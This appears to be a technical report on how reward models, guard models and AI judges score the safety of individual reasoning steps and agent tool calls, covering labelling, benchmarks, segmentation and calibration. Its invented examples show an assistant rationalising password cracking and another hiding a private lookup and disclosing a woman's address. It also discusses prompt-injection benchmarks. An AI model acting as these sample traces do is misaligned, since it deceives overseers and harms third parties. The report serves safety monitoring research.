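# Evaluating step-level safety judgements of reward models: labels, annotator agreement, benchmarks and calibration

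## Reward models that score each step, and why safety is judged there

A reward model assigns a numerical score to another model's output. Developers mainly use these scores to choose the best-scoring answer from several samples, or to train a model with reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards outputs that receive higher scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common design, a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt to score the better answer above the worse one.

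A single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Researchers have therefore built reward models that also score the intermediate steps, which can be lines of a mathematical solution, passages of a model's reasoning trace, or actions that an agent takes through software tools. Some of these models now score safety instead of correctness. How far such a score can be trusted depends on where the labels came from, whether people agree on them, how well the model does on test data, and whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 90%.

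Outcome reward models (ORMs) learn only from the final result. Each training example is a solution labelled correct or incorrect, and the usual method copies that label to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the solution. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the ORM learns to score the mistake as correct. Process reward models (PRMs) learn from labels on individual steps.

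### The score for one step

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the steps that follow it. A PRM's score for step t is r(x, y₁…yₜ), a number between 0 and 1. It depends on the prompt and on the prefix, meaning everything up to and including the step, and on nothing that comes later. In a safety PRM the score stands for the probability that step t is safe. If cₜ is the annotator's label (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

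L = − Σₜ [ cₜ log r(x, y₁…yₜ) + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − r(x, y₁…yₜ)) ]

A step adds little to the loss when it is labelled safe and scores high, or is labelled unsafe and scores low, and it adds a lot when its score strongly contradicts the label. The textbook gives this formula for correct and incorrect steps, and using it for safety changes only what the labels mean.

In an invented example, a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi unnoticed, and the model writes a four-step trace before it answers.

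| Step | Text of the trace | Score (probability safe) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants access to a neighbour's network. | 0.97 | safe |
| 2 | That would be unauthorised access, which is illegal. | 0.95 | safe |
| 3 | They probably just forgot their own password, so helping is fine. | 0.40 | unsafe |
| 4 | So here is a plan for cracking the password. | 0.05 | unsafe |

With a cutoff of 0.5, step 3 is the first unsafe step. The four steps add 0.03, 0.05, 0.51 and 0.05 to the loss, so most of the total of 0.64 comes from step 3, the one doubtful step. If the annotator had labelled step 3 safe, as a harmless guess about the user, it would have added 0.92, and training would have pushed its score up instead of down. A PRM learns most from the labels on doubtful steps, which are also the labels most likely to be a matter of opinion.

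To compare whole traces, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, and the result depends on how they do it. The product of the four scores is 0.02 and the minimum is 0.05, but the mean is 0.59, which would pass the same cut of 0.5 although the trace contains a plan for a break-in. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, instead use the scores to calculate how likely the first error is to fall at each step. They multiply the "fine so far" probabilities of the earlier steps by the "not fine" probability of the step in question. In the example this gives 55% for step 3, 35% for step 4 and 2% for no unsafe step at all. These products can be read as probabilities only if the scores are calibrated, that is, if they match observed frequencies.

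Gadetsky and colleagues note that some PRMs predict whether a partial solution will eventually reach a correct answer, not whether the latest step is correct. These PRMs often learn from Monte Carlo labels, which record how often fresh continuations from a step succeed. For safety, the two kinds of score can differ widely. Step 2 above is acceptable on its own, but if the model usually goes on to comply after writing it, a PRM that predicts the outcome would still give it a low score.

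### Guard models and LLM judges

Most systems that judge safety step by step are not PRMs in the strict sense. Many are guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text or actions as safe or unsafe, usually to screen a deployed product's inputs and outputs. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 categories of harm in Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, including violent crime and hate. Others are LLM judges, which are general language models that receive the rules in a prompt and need no special training. For instance, the judge prompt in *SAVeR²* (2026) contains a query, a summary of its risks and the model's thinking. The judge gives half a point if the thinking covers every listed risk and another half if it contains nothing harmful. The sum becomes a training reward for the whole trace.

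These types overlap. *VeriGate* (2026) lists generative PRMs, which write their verdicts as text, alongside PRMs that output a number. One of the models in *ScalePRM* (2025) produces a short rationale before marking each step correct or incorrect, as a judge does. A guard model can also serve as a reward model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) calculates its reward by dividing the probability that a guard model assigns to the word "safe" by the sum of the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". This guard scores a complete response rather than a single step.

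Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define the task of an agent guard in nearly the same form as that of a PRM. The guard receives the user's request, the history of actions and results, and the agent's proposed next action, and it returns a label for that action. Because of this shared form, this report groups PRMs, guard models and LLM judges as step scorers whenever they give a verdict on a single step. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, also belong in this group. The grouping is based only on inputs and outputs. A judge that writes a long rationale is slower and more expensive to run than a PRM that scores a whole trace in one pass, and the two may well fail on different cases, so good results for one kind of scorer are weak evidence about another.

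### Step scoring grew up in mathematics

The methods for scoring each step come from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for ambiguous steps, so the researchers could decide later how to count them. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They mostly saw solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) had rated highly but that had wrong final answers, because labels are more useful for training where the PRM is already mistaken.

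The resulting PRM picked a correct solution from many samples for 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, against 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. The PRM and ORM had different training sets, so the team repeated the comparison at small scale, using the same solutions to train both kinds of model, and step labels again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues also argued, without testing the claim, that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse instead of results that a model might reach by any means. Their labels were about mathematics, and they said it was unknown how far the results would apply beyond it.

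Two benchmarks then tested the scorers directly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, and a scorer must either declare each one free of errors or mark its earliest wrong step. Only the earliest counts, because a later step may follow validly from a false premise, and people can disagree about whether to call it correct. Among solutions with the right final answer, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest Olympiad problems, and a check of final answers alone would have missed these errors.

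ProcessBench scores a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which is low if either accuracy is low. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a judge, scored 87.9. The best PRM, trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 56.5, and Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored 31.5. These models date from 2024, but the benchmark is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses it, counting the first step with a score below 0.5 as the predicted error.

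*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests finer distinctions. To build it, the researchers mostly took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert chosen kinds of errors, such as circular logic, contradictions or missing conditions. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. The best model scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people and 50 for random guessing. Some PRMs rarely marked steps as wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones. The same bias towards accepting steps would be dangerous in a safety scorer, and an average over all steps could easily hide it.

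Safety scoring adopted these methods without the reference answers that come with mathematical problems. Even the doctoral-level annotators of ProcessBench hesitated so much over the harder problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions to consult. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions being annotated, chiefly because too few annotators agreed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes mathematics and code, which programs can check, from open-ended tasks, where the scores of reward models and judges are only proxies for what people want. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists difficulty of definition among the weaknesses of process rewards.

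A safety label depends on a written policy and on context. The policy behind the *SAVeR²* judge forbids the model from speculating about harmful techniques even in its private thinking, so step 4 of the Wi-Fi trace fails whatever the answer turns out to be. A policy concerned only with what reaches the user could allow the step. Context can also change the label of a sentence. Kakkar and colleagues label "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" as an acknowledgement of risk if a refusal follows and as a performative disclaimer if harmful help follows. This is a particular problem for PRMs, because a PRM's score depends only on the prefix and the deciding evidence comes after the sentence.

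### Why the final answer is not enough

If the Wi-Fi trace ended in a refusal, a check of the answer alone would miss the plan in step 4. Harmless-looking reasoning can also lead to a harmful answer. For these reasons, *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores the trace and the answer separately, each on 20 safety principles and a severity scale from 1 to 5.

An unsafe reasoning trace that ends in a refusal seems harmless in a single conversation if the trace stays hidden, but users of open-weight models, which run on anyone's hardware, can read it. The stronger reason to score each step concerns training. Kakkar and colleagues point out that two traces can reach similarly safe-looking answers through very different reasoning, so a reward based only on the answer cannot distinguish them and may leave the worse reasoning uncorrected. They also describe harmful compliance as building up in stages, from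 overriding a refusal to making excuses to carrying out the request, which would give a monitor the chance to interrupt early. Both points are plausible, but neither shows by itself that better step scores lead to safer models.

The case for judging each step is much simpler for agents. An agent can send an email, move money or delete a file, so a reviewer who sees only the finished trajectory may be too late to prevent the damage. Mou and colleagues therefore judge each proposed tool call before it runs. The danger may come from a malicious user or from a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party has planted in material the agent reads. The tool itself may be harmful, or the agent may call an ordinary tool with risky arguments.

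### Counting a scorer's errors

A model that judges every step has many chances to flag a safe step or miss an unsafe one. Mou and colleagues tested scorers on 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, of which 352 were unsafe. The counts below are derived from their published accuracy and recall for GPT-4o, used as a prompted judge, and Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model built to screen text.

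| | GPT-4o | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls flagged (true positives) | 352 | 6 |
| Unsafe calls missed (false negatives) | 0 | 346 |
| Safe calls flagged (false positives) | 540 | 13 |
| Safe calls passed (true negatives) | 328 | 855 |

- **Recall** is the share of unsafe steps that the scorer flags: 352 of 352, or 100%, for GPT-4o and 1.7% for Qwen3Guard.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 352 of 892, or 39.5%, against 6 of 19, or 31.6%.
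- **The false positive rate** is the share of safe steps that the scorer flags: 540 of 868, or 62.2%, against 1.5%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 56.6% against 3.2%.

Accuracy reverses this ranking, with 55.7% for GPT-4o and 70.6% for Qwen3Guard. But a program that called every step safe would reach 71.1%, because most of the steps are safe. F1 is also limited, because it ignores safe steps that a scorer correctly passes. Flagging every step in this set as unsafe would give an F1 of 44.8%.

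Precision also depends on how common unsafe steps are, and they make up 29% of this test set. If they made up 1% of an agent's steps and GPT-4o kept the same recall and false positive rate, fewer than 2 in 100 of its flags would be correct. Even a 5% false positive rate adds up over a long task. If errors are independent, a run of 20 safe steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Published F1 scores are not always comparable. ProcessBench uses "F1" for the harmonic mean of two accuracies, which is zero for a scorer that flags everything. PRMBench combines an F1 for correct steps with an F1 for faulty ones. In safety work the positive class is usually "unsafe", but readers need to check this before comparing two scores.

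## What counts as a step, and what makes a step unsafe

Scoring a trace step by step requires deciding where each step begins and ends. Agents act through separate tool calls, so their steps are largely separated already. Mou and colleagues count one proposed call, together with the reasoning the agent writes just before it, as one step. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains a monitor for agents, likewise labels only the agent's own actions and treats messages from the user or the environment as context. A reasoning trace is continuous text, so developers have to choose where to divide it.

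### Where to cut a trace

Most researchers start a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this choice by citing PRM800K, where large-scale human labelling suggested that paragraph breaks often mark the start of a new subgoal in a solution. It also acknowledges that few studies have tested segmentation methods directly. This evidence from mathematics may not apply to safety, because a model's reasoning about a harmful request may well shift towards or away from compliance in the middle of a paragraph.

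*Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits a trace at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which works better for code and algebra. It rejects using a language model to split the trace by meaning, because the splits vary between attempts and the model may alter the text as it copies it. *SafeRBench* (2025) uses GPT-4o to divide each trace into "micro-thought chunks" and give each chunk one of six intent labels.

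Splitting a trace at the end of each sentence is simpler, but it can produce very long steps that mix different kinds of content. In the sentence-level dataset of Kakkar and colleagues, one "sentence" from a trace about fake identity documents runs to several hundred words. It includes the model's attempt to interpret a garbled question, an account of how officials spot forgeries, and advice on avoiding detection, all under a single label for supplying harmful knowledge.

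The size of a step also changes the statistics. In an invented example, a parcel company's assistant has access to the customer database, and an employee asks it where his former partner now lives. The assistant writes ten sentences before it acts. An annotator marks a sentence unsafe if it excuses, hides or plans the disclosure:

1. The user is asking where his former partner lives.
2. She moved in March and hasn't told him.
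3. He probably only wants to return her things, so helping is fine. (unsafe)
4. Her surname is a common one.
5. Looking her up for private reasons would be illegal.
6. If I log it as a delivery query, nobody will notice. (unsafe)
7. He wrote in English, so I'll answer in English.
8. He asked for a short answer.
9. I'll search the database and send him what I find. (unsafe)
10. The reply should start with a greeting.

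| Size of a step | Share unsafe if one unsafe sentence is enough | Share unsafe if most sentences must be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Two sentences | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Five sentences | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

The position of the unsafe sentences also matters. If they were sentences 6, 7 and 8, and one unsafe sentence still made a whole step unsafe, 40% of the pairs and 50% of the five-sentence passages would be unsafe. A precision or F1 measured on sentences therefore isn't comparable with one measured on paragraphs. Longer steps also delay intervention. A monitor that waits for five-sentence passages can't react until the end of sentence 5, even though the first unsafe sentence in the original example is sentence 3.

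### Five meanings of "unsafe"

Researchers use "unsafe step" for at least five different things.

- Harmful content: the text of the step is harmful in itself, whoever reads it and whatever surrounds it. Guard models built to screen text mostly work with categories of this kind.
- Role in harm: the step helps to move the model towards harm, for instance by excusing the request. Kakkar and colleagues instruct their annotating model to label each sentence by function, not topic.
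- Harm on execution: carrying out the step would cause damage. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, look for the earliest action that would have a concrete hazardous result if the agent executed it.
- Raised risk: the step makes a harmful outcome more likely, whether or not it does any harm itself.
- Faulty reasoning: the reasoning is illogical, runs in circles or follows an attacker's planted instructions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, call this "reasoning safety" and treat it as independent of whether the content is harmful.

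Two systems illustrate how early risk can rise before harm occurs. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a chatbot's internal state after the first token of a response to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. Lin and colleagues assign training targets to an agent's last three actions before the hazardous one. With the settings they chose, the targets are 1 for the nearest action, 0.51 for the one before it and 0.26 for the one before that. These targets come from an exponential formula, not from how often such actions led to harm, so a model that reproduced them exactly wouldn't be giving probabilities of harm.

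After the ten sentences, the assistant in the example searches the database, notes the address in its private reasoning, and shares the customer's record with the employee. The table applies all five meanings to these three new steps and two of the earlier sentences. The harm to prevent is assumed to be the employee getting the address.

| Step | Harmful content | Role in harm | Harm on execution | Raised risk | Faulty reasoning |
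|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He probably only wants to return her things, so helping is fine." | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Looking her up for private reasons would be illegal." | no | depends on what follows | no | depends on the model | no |
| Tool call: search the database for her name | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| "She now lives at 14 Mill Lane." | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tool call: share record 4471 with the employee | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

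A scorer that checks only for harmful content would flag the address in the private reasoning, where the employee can't see it, and pass the call that discloses it, which contains only a record number and a name. If harm is judged by what happens when a step is executed, the reasoning is safe and the call is unsafe. The search is safe in the table only because the harm in question is disclosure. Under a policy that treats any unauthorised lookup as a breach, the search would be the first harmful action.

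Faulty reasoning appears only in the first row, where the assistant draws a convenient conclusion without evidence. The later steps follow logically enough from it. A wrong sum in a cake recipe is also "unsafe" in the sense of faulty reasoning, but in none of the other four senses. If a hidden instruction in an email had prompted the assistant to share the record, the same call would count as hijacked.

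A scorer built for one meaning of "unsafe" can therefore fail badly on test data labelled under another. This probably explains part of Qwen3Guard's very low recall on the AgentDojo tool calls. Qwen3Guard is a guard for text, and the attacks used ordinary tools, such as one for sending email, with harmful arguments. Its low recall is good evidence against using it to check tool calls, but weak evidence about how well it detects harmful text.

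### Hard cases

The sentence about illegality has no settled label under role in harm, because it can be a real warning before a refusal or an empty disclaimer before compliance. *RAPO* (2026) counts any sentence containing a string such as "illegal", "harm", "careful" or "avoid" as safe reasoning, whatever its role. It uses the count to measure how much safe reasoning a trace contains and describes the matching as accurate enough for that purpose. But the rule would be risky for labelling steps. In the trace about fake identity documents, Kakkar and colleagues label a sentence beginning "To avoid being caught" as concealment of harm, but the rule would count it as safe because it contains "avoid".

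A model may also have to discuss a harmful topic in order to refuse. Suppose the assistant had written: "A stalker could use this address to wait outside her home, so I shouldn't give it out." This sentence protects the woman, but a classifier that reacts to topics may flag the mention of stalking. Kakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which the F1 of established safety classifiers fell by as much as 20 points on reasoning traces, partly because traces often mention harmful subjects harmlessly. Detailed refusals are harder to label. If a model lists the steps of making a poison while explaining why it won't help, the list is harmful content even though it supports a refusal. Whether that step should be labelled unsafe depends on whether anyone can read the trace.

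Some tool calls look dangerous but are authorised. The database search that was wrong for the jealous employee is routine for a colleague whose parcel has come back undelivered. Lin and colleagues therefore tell annotators not to count an action as a hazard merely because it is sensitive or looks unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) builds this distinction into its training data. It generates an unsafe trajectory around a chosen first unsafe action, then generates two safe continuations from the point just before that action. It also generates a separate harmless trajectory that uses the same tools legitimately. A scorer that learned to flag tools by name, or situations by their general appearance, would do badly on these training examples.

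In other cases, harm comes from a combination of steps. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action is routine, but together they expose confidential data. If an unsafe step is one that causes harm on execution, only creating the link is unsafe, and a scorer can recognise this only if it has a record of where the file came from. If an unsafe step is one that raises the risk of harm, the two earlier actions are suspicious too. Flagging them would stop the leak sooner, but it would also interrupt people who move files for good reasons.

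One way to handle unclear steps is to add a borderline label. Mou and colleagues include a request to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as genuine. They label the call that makes the video potentially unsafe and the call that posts it unsafe. But in this part of their data, they also label all other tool calls that serve a malicious request potentially unsafe, even a simple search, so the label reflects the request more than the action.

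### When the label depends on what comes next

Several of these labels require knowledge of what comes later in the trace. Kakkar and colleagues gave the model that labelled their sentences the whole trace, but a PRM or a real-time guard receives only the prefix.

Suppose that a model produces exactly the same prefix 100 times, ending with the sentence about illegality. It goes on to comply in 60 cases and to refuse in the other 40. Annotators who have read to the end label the sentence unsafe in the 60 cases and safe in the 40. The scorer receives identical input each time. If it always answers "unsafe", it's right 60% of the time, and if it always answers "safe", 40%. Answering at random doesn't help. If it says "unsafe" with probability q, its expected accuracy is

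0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which reaches its maximum of 60% when q is 1. In general, if a share p of identical prefixes leads to the unsafe label, no verdict based on the prefix can be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. Better training or a bigger scorer doesn't raise this limit. Reading the model's internal activations doesn't raise it either when the same model wrote all the traces, because the activations at that point are themselves calculated from the prefix.

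A scorer that gives a probability can still be useful for prefixes like this one. The best score is a 0.4 probability of "safe", which matches the observed frequency, although any yes-or-no verdict derived from it will often be wrong. The average cross-entropy loss at that score is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 for a score of 0.5, and training cannot reduce it further. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would count the unavoidable errors as failures of the scorer.

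The *ForeSight* predictor, which uses labels from complete responses, predicts from a prefix whether the full response will be harmful. It was right about 65% to 88% of the time across five benchmarks when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the responses, so prefixes evidently carry information about what follows. The errors reflect both unavoidable uncertainty and the predictor's own mistakes, and accuracy also depends on how common harmful responses are in each benchmark. *ForeSight* kept only responses on which three judge models agreed, which may have made the task easier than it would be in use.

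The problem is milder for harm on execution. Sharing the customer's record is harmful whatever the assistant does afterwards, and a scorer can normally tell that from the prefix. There are exceptions, such as a script whose effects become clear only when it runs.

One way to address the hindsight problem is to base the label only on what the prefix shows, as *JANUS* (2026) does for agents. A prefix is unsafe if it already gives sufficient evidence that the trajectory will lead to harm, and "potential unsafe" if it shows real risk without explicit harmful intent. Under this rule, all 100 identical prefixes in the example would get the same label, so a perfect scorer could be right every time.

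Ignoring the ending makes the labels more consistent, but they no longer separate the 60 traces that went on to comply from the 40 that refused, so they don't distinguish honest caution from an empty disclaimer at that sentence. Uncertain cases also collect in the middle category, which holds 22,415 of the 75,180 training examples in *JANUS*, or about 30%. The restriction works only if the annotator follows it. GPT-5.5 produced both the labels and a summary of how each trajectory continued, so knowledge of the outcome may have influenced the labels unless it did the two tasks separately.

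How the text is divided into steps also affects this problem. If the assistant writes "That would be illegal, but he only wants to return her things" as one sentence, the excuse is part of the step and the prefix is enough to judge it. If the same words are split into two sentences, the label of the first depends on the second.

Labelling steps with hindsight is not a problem when the scorer can see the whole trace. A judge that grades finished traces during training can use the ending to tell a disclaimer from a warning. But it can't serve as a real-time guard, and a PRM trained on its labels still has to score each step without seeing the ending.

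### Marking only the first unsafe step

Many datasets record only one position in each unsafe trace, the earliest step that crosses the boundary. The rule came from mathematics, where PRM800K and ProcessBench both use it. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks text while a model is still writing it, applies the rule to safety. Annotators mark the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence. Prefixes that end before that sentence count as safe, even though the response later turns harmful, and prefixes that extend past it count as unsafe. Lin and colleagues instead give positive risk targets to the actions leading up to the hazard. The same early prefix could therefore train one scorer to pass it and another to flag it.

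After the first unsafe step, a label is ambiguous because it can describe either the step alone or the whole prefix ending at that step. In the ten-sentence trace, where sentence 3 is the first unsafe one, three sentences are unsafe when judged individually, but eight prefixes are unsafe because every prefix from sentence 3 onwards counts. Sentence 10, about starting with a greeting, is harmless on its own but is the last line of a plan to disclose someone's address. Mou and colleagues judge each action separately, so in one of their examples, a call that looks up relationship advice is labelled safe even though it comes right after the agent tampers with a patient's data.

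A working guard would also stop the agent at the first unsafe step, so the later steps wouldn't exist and a correct verdict on them would have no practical value. *StepSafe* therefore marks three points in an unsafe trajectory: the first observable signal of danger, the boundary, and the last action at which the harm can still be prevented. The monitor should let the agent continue before the signal, ask for confirmation between the signal and the boundary, and stop the agent from the boundary to the last preventable action. It earns no credit for prevention if it stops the agent later than that.

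Marking only the first unsafe step also loses information. If a dataset records only sentence 3, a model that makes one poor excuse and then refuses looks the same as a model that makes the same excuse and then gives out the address. The dataset also can't show severity, since the earliest unsafe step is often the mildest. The later labels may be the most valuable for training a model to recover from a bad start.

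The rule also doesn't settle which unsafe step comes first. In the extended example, the earliest unsafe step is sentence 3 under role in harm and faulty reasoning, the note of the address under harmful content, and the final tool call under harm on execution. Under raised risk, it depends on how the model usually continues. Even after annotators have fixed a definition, some trajectories have no defensible point at which they become unsafe. *StepSafe* and Lin and colleagues both keep these cases for judging whole trajectories but exclude them from measures of timing, so their timing results cover only trajectories with a clear first unsafe step.

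## How step-level safety labels are made

After defining "unsafe", researchers need a way to apply the definition to thousands of steps. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), which deals with reasoning about images, lists three ways to label steps: using people, using a language model, or using a program that samples many continuations from each step and counts how they end. Safety researchers also generate trajectories around an unsafe step chosen in advance, or take labels from software that searches code for vulnerabilities. These methods differ in price and in what their labels mean.

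### Human labels

In the standard procedure, researchers write a guideline that defines the labels and covers hard cases. At least two annotators then label each step separately. A third person or a discussion settles their disagreements, a stage called adjudication.

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used a small version of this procedure to test guards for robots. Each test item pairs an image of a real scene with one proposed action, such as watering a plant above a power strip. Five of the authors devised the scenarios, collected 329 images in homes, laboratories and other places, labelled them, and checked one another's labels.

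Human labels are expensive because an annotator has to know the earlier steps to judge the current one. Annotators also apply the guideline inconsistently near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and adjudication corrects this only where they disagree. If they share a mistaken idea of what is dangerous, the error goes unnoticed. This is a particular risk when the people checking the labels also wrote the scenarios, as in *EMBGUARD*, because they know what each scene is supposed to show.

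### Model labels with human review

A language model can label far more steps for the same money. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) uses a prompted model to label each sentence of a reasoning trace by its function. The labels include stating an intention to comply, giving a detail that helps the harmful plan, and noting a risk while giving such details. Like the model that labelled Kakkar and colleagues' sentences, this one receives the whole trace, so it can recognise an empty disclaimer. But the prompt also states that the user's request is harmful, which may make the model more likely to label neutral sentences as harmful.

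Lin and colleagues combined model labels with human review. They needed the first hazardous step of every unsafe trajectory in four agent benchmarks, and most existing benchmarks label only whole trajectories. Their protocol works as follows:

1. If a benchmark already has reliable step labels, the team keeps them and audits them.
2. Otherwise, GPT-5.1 proposes labels.
3. Two people review each trajectory independently, using the evidence in it and the consequences of each action. They look for the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary on its own.
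4. Adjudication settles their disagreements.
5. Trajectories without a reliable boundary drop out of the timing measures, as noted earlier.

Adjudication changed 4.8% of the samples from AgentDojo, 6.7% from Agent Security Bench and 8.9% from ASSE-Security, so the hazardous step was usually clear enough for the reviewers to settle without it. The typical error of this method is anchoring. If GPT-5.1 proposes a plausible but wrong step and both reviewers accept it, there is no disagreement to adjudicate. The audit by Lin and colleagues compares the reviewers with each other, not with people who labelled the same trajectories without a proposal. Having people label a small sample without proposals would show how much the proposals influenced the reviewers.

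Dropping the unclear trajectories also changes the test. The main timing measure is the share of unsafe trajectories in which the guard intervenes before the first hazardous step. Suppose a guard does so in 90% of the clear unsafe trajectories, and the researchers dropped 15% of all unsafe trajectories as unclear. The guard's rate over the full set would be 76.5% if it intervened too late in every dropped case and 91.5% if it intervened in time in all of them, so the published 90% would be close to the best case.

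The dropped trajectories are probably also harder than average, because harm that builds up gradually is less likely to have a clear starting point. Lin and colleagues designed their guard to anticipate this kind of harm. Dropping these cases is reasonable, since forcing reviewers to pick a step would add arbitrary labels, but readers need to know how many were dropped.

### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. The method comes from mathematics, where *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used it to train a PRM without human step labels. A model starts from a partial solution and finishes it several times, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. As *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it, the label of step t is

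cₜ = (continuations from step t that reach the correct answer) ÷ (all continuations from step t).

For safety, the equivalent label is the share of continuations that end in harm. If a model continues a prefix eight times and two of the continuations end in harm, the estimated risk is 2/8 = 0.25. Its standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8), or about 0.15, so the true risk could easily be 0.1 or 0.5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

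Monte Carlo labels measure raised risk and avoid the hindsight problem. In the earlier example of 100 identical prefixes, every copy would get a label close to 0.6, given enough continuations, instead of 60 copies being labelled unsafe and 40 safe.

The same property makes the labels misleading about the step itself. The table below uses the Wi-Fi trace from the first section, with invented results for eight continuations from each of three steps. The middle column shows the results when a judge reads only the final answers, and the last column shows them when it also reads the complete traces.

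| Last step of the prefix | Risk label from answers alone | Risk label from traces and answers |
|---|---|---|
| "The user wants access to a neighbour's network." | 3/8 = 0.38 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| "They probably just forgot their own password, so helping is fine." | 5/8 = 0.63 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| "So here is a plan for cracking the password." | 2/8 = 0.25 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

In this example the model usually refuses after writing the plan. When the judge reads only the answers, the most harmful of the three steps therefore gets the lowest risk label, and a PRM trained on these labels would learn to accept that step. When the judge also reads the trace, it marks every continuation as unsafe because of the plan. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a verdict on the answer alone, a combination of separate verdicts on the trace and the answer, and a single verdict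 on the complete response. Anyone using Monte Carlo labels for safety has to make the same choice, which can change a label from 0.25 to 1.

Some researchers turn the counts into yes-or-no labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labels a mathematical step correct if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. This rule doesn't work well for safety, because calling a step safe if at least one continuation is safe would pass nearly everything. The opposite rule, which calls a step unsafe if at least one of the eight continuations is harmful, would flag about a third of prefixes whose true risk is only 5%.

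The main resource needed is computing power. Xie and colleagues labelled about a million steps with eight continuations each, roughly eight million in total. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces the computation with a binary search for the first error. If no continuation from the middle of a solution succeeds, the first error is very likely in the first half, and the search continues there. A 16-step solution then needs about four checks instead of 16. The shortcut depends on solutions rarely recovering from errors. A model that writes a harmful plan and then refuses does recover, so a search based on final answers could miss the plan.

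At least two safety projects use Monte Carlo labels, both for text that a model is still writing. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) samples continuations of a partial response, scores each completed text with a guard model and averages the scores. A prefix gets a low risk label if its continuations are usually harmless, even if the original response turned out to be unsafe. *ProbGuard* (2026) likewise estimates risk as the share of sampled responses that a judge classifies as unsafe. Neither method labels an agent's actions, which would be harder because every continuation needs a copy of the environment in the same state, and harmful actions must not have real effects.

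*STAIR* (2025) uses a related method to choose training data. It treats each reasoning step as a node in a search tree, scores the finished responses for helpfulness and safety, and passes the scores back to the steps that led to them. Greater helpfulness raises the score of a safe response and lowers the score of an unsafe one, so detailed instructions for a crime score lower than vague ones.

Monte Carlo labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. Xie and colleagues treat this as a basic flaw, because whether a mathematical step is correct shouldn't depend on which model finishes the solution. The objection applies only partly to safety, because a guard that monitors one particular model needs labels that reflect how that model tends to continue. Those labels go out of date when the developer updates the model. A guard meant for many models needs broader labels, so *Predict,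 Don't React* draws continuations from a mixture of models. But if one model's continuations of a prefix are harmful 10% of the time and another's are harmful 60% of the time, an equal mixture gives a label of 0.35, which describes neither model well.

There is also no answer key for safety, so a guard model or judge has to classify the continuations as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes end up in the labels. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Even with many sampled continuations, a prefix with no risk would then get an average label of about 0.05 instead of 0, and a prefix that always leads to harm would get about 0.80 instead of 1.

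### Constructed trajectories

Real agents rarely do anything unsafe, so collecting enough examples from their logs would take a long time. *StepGuard* instead builds its training examples around a chosen first unsafe action, called the anchor. Its data engine, StepGen, samples a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. The language model GLM-5.1 turns these into a plan that specifies the anchor, then writes the agent's thoughts and actions and most of the tools' responses.

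The two safe versions share the steps before the anchor. In one, the agent refuses to take the risky action, and in the other it explains the risk and continues the task safely.

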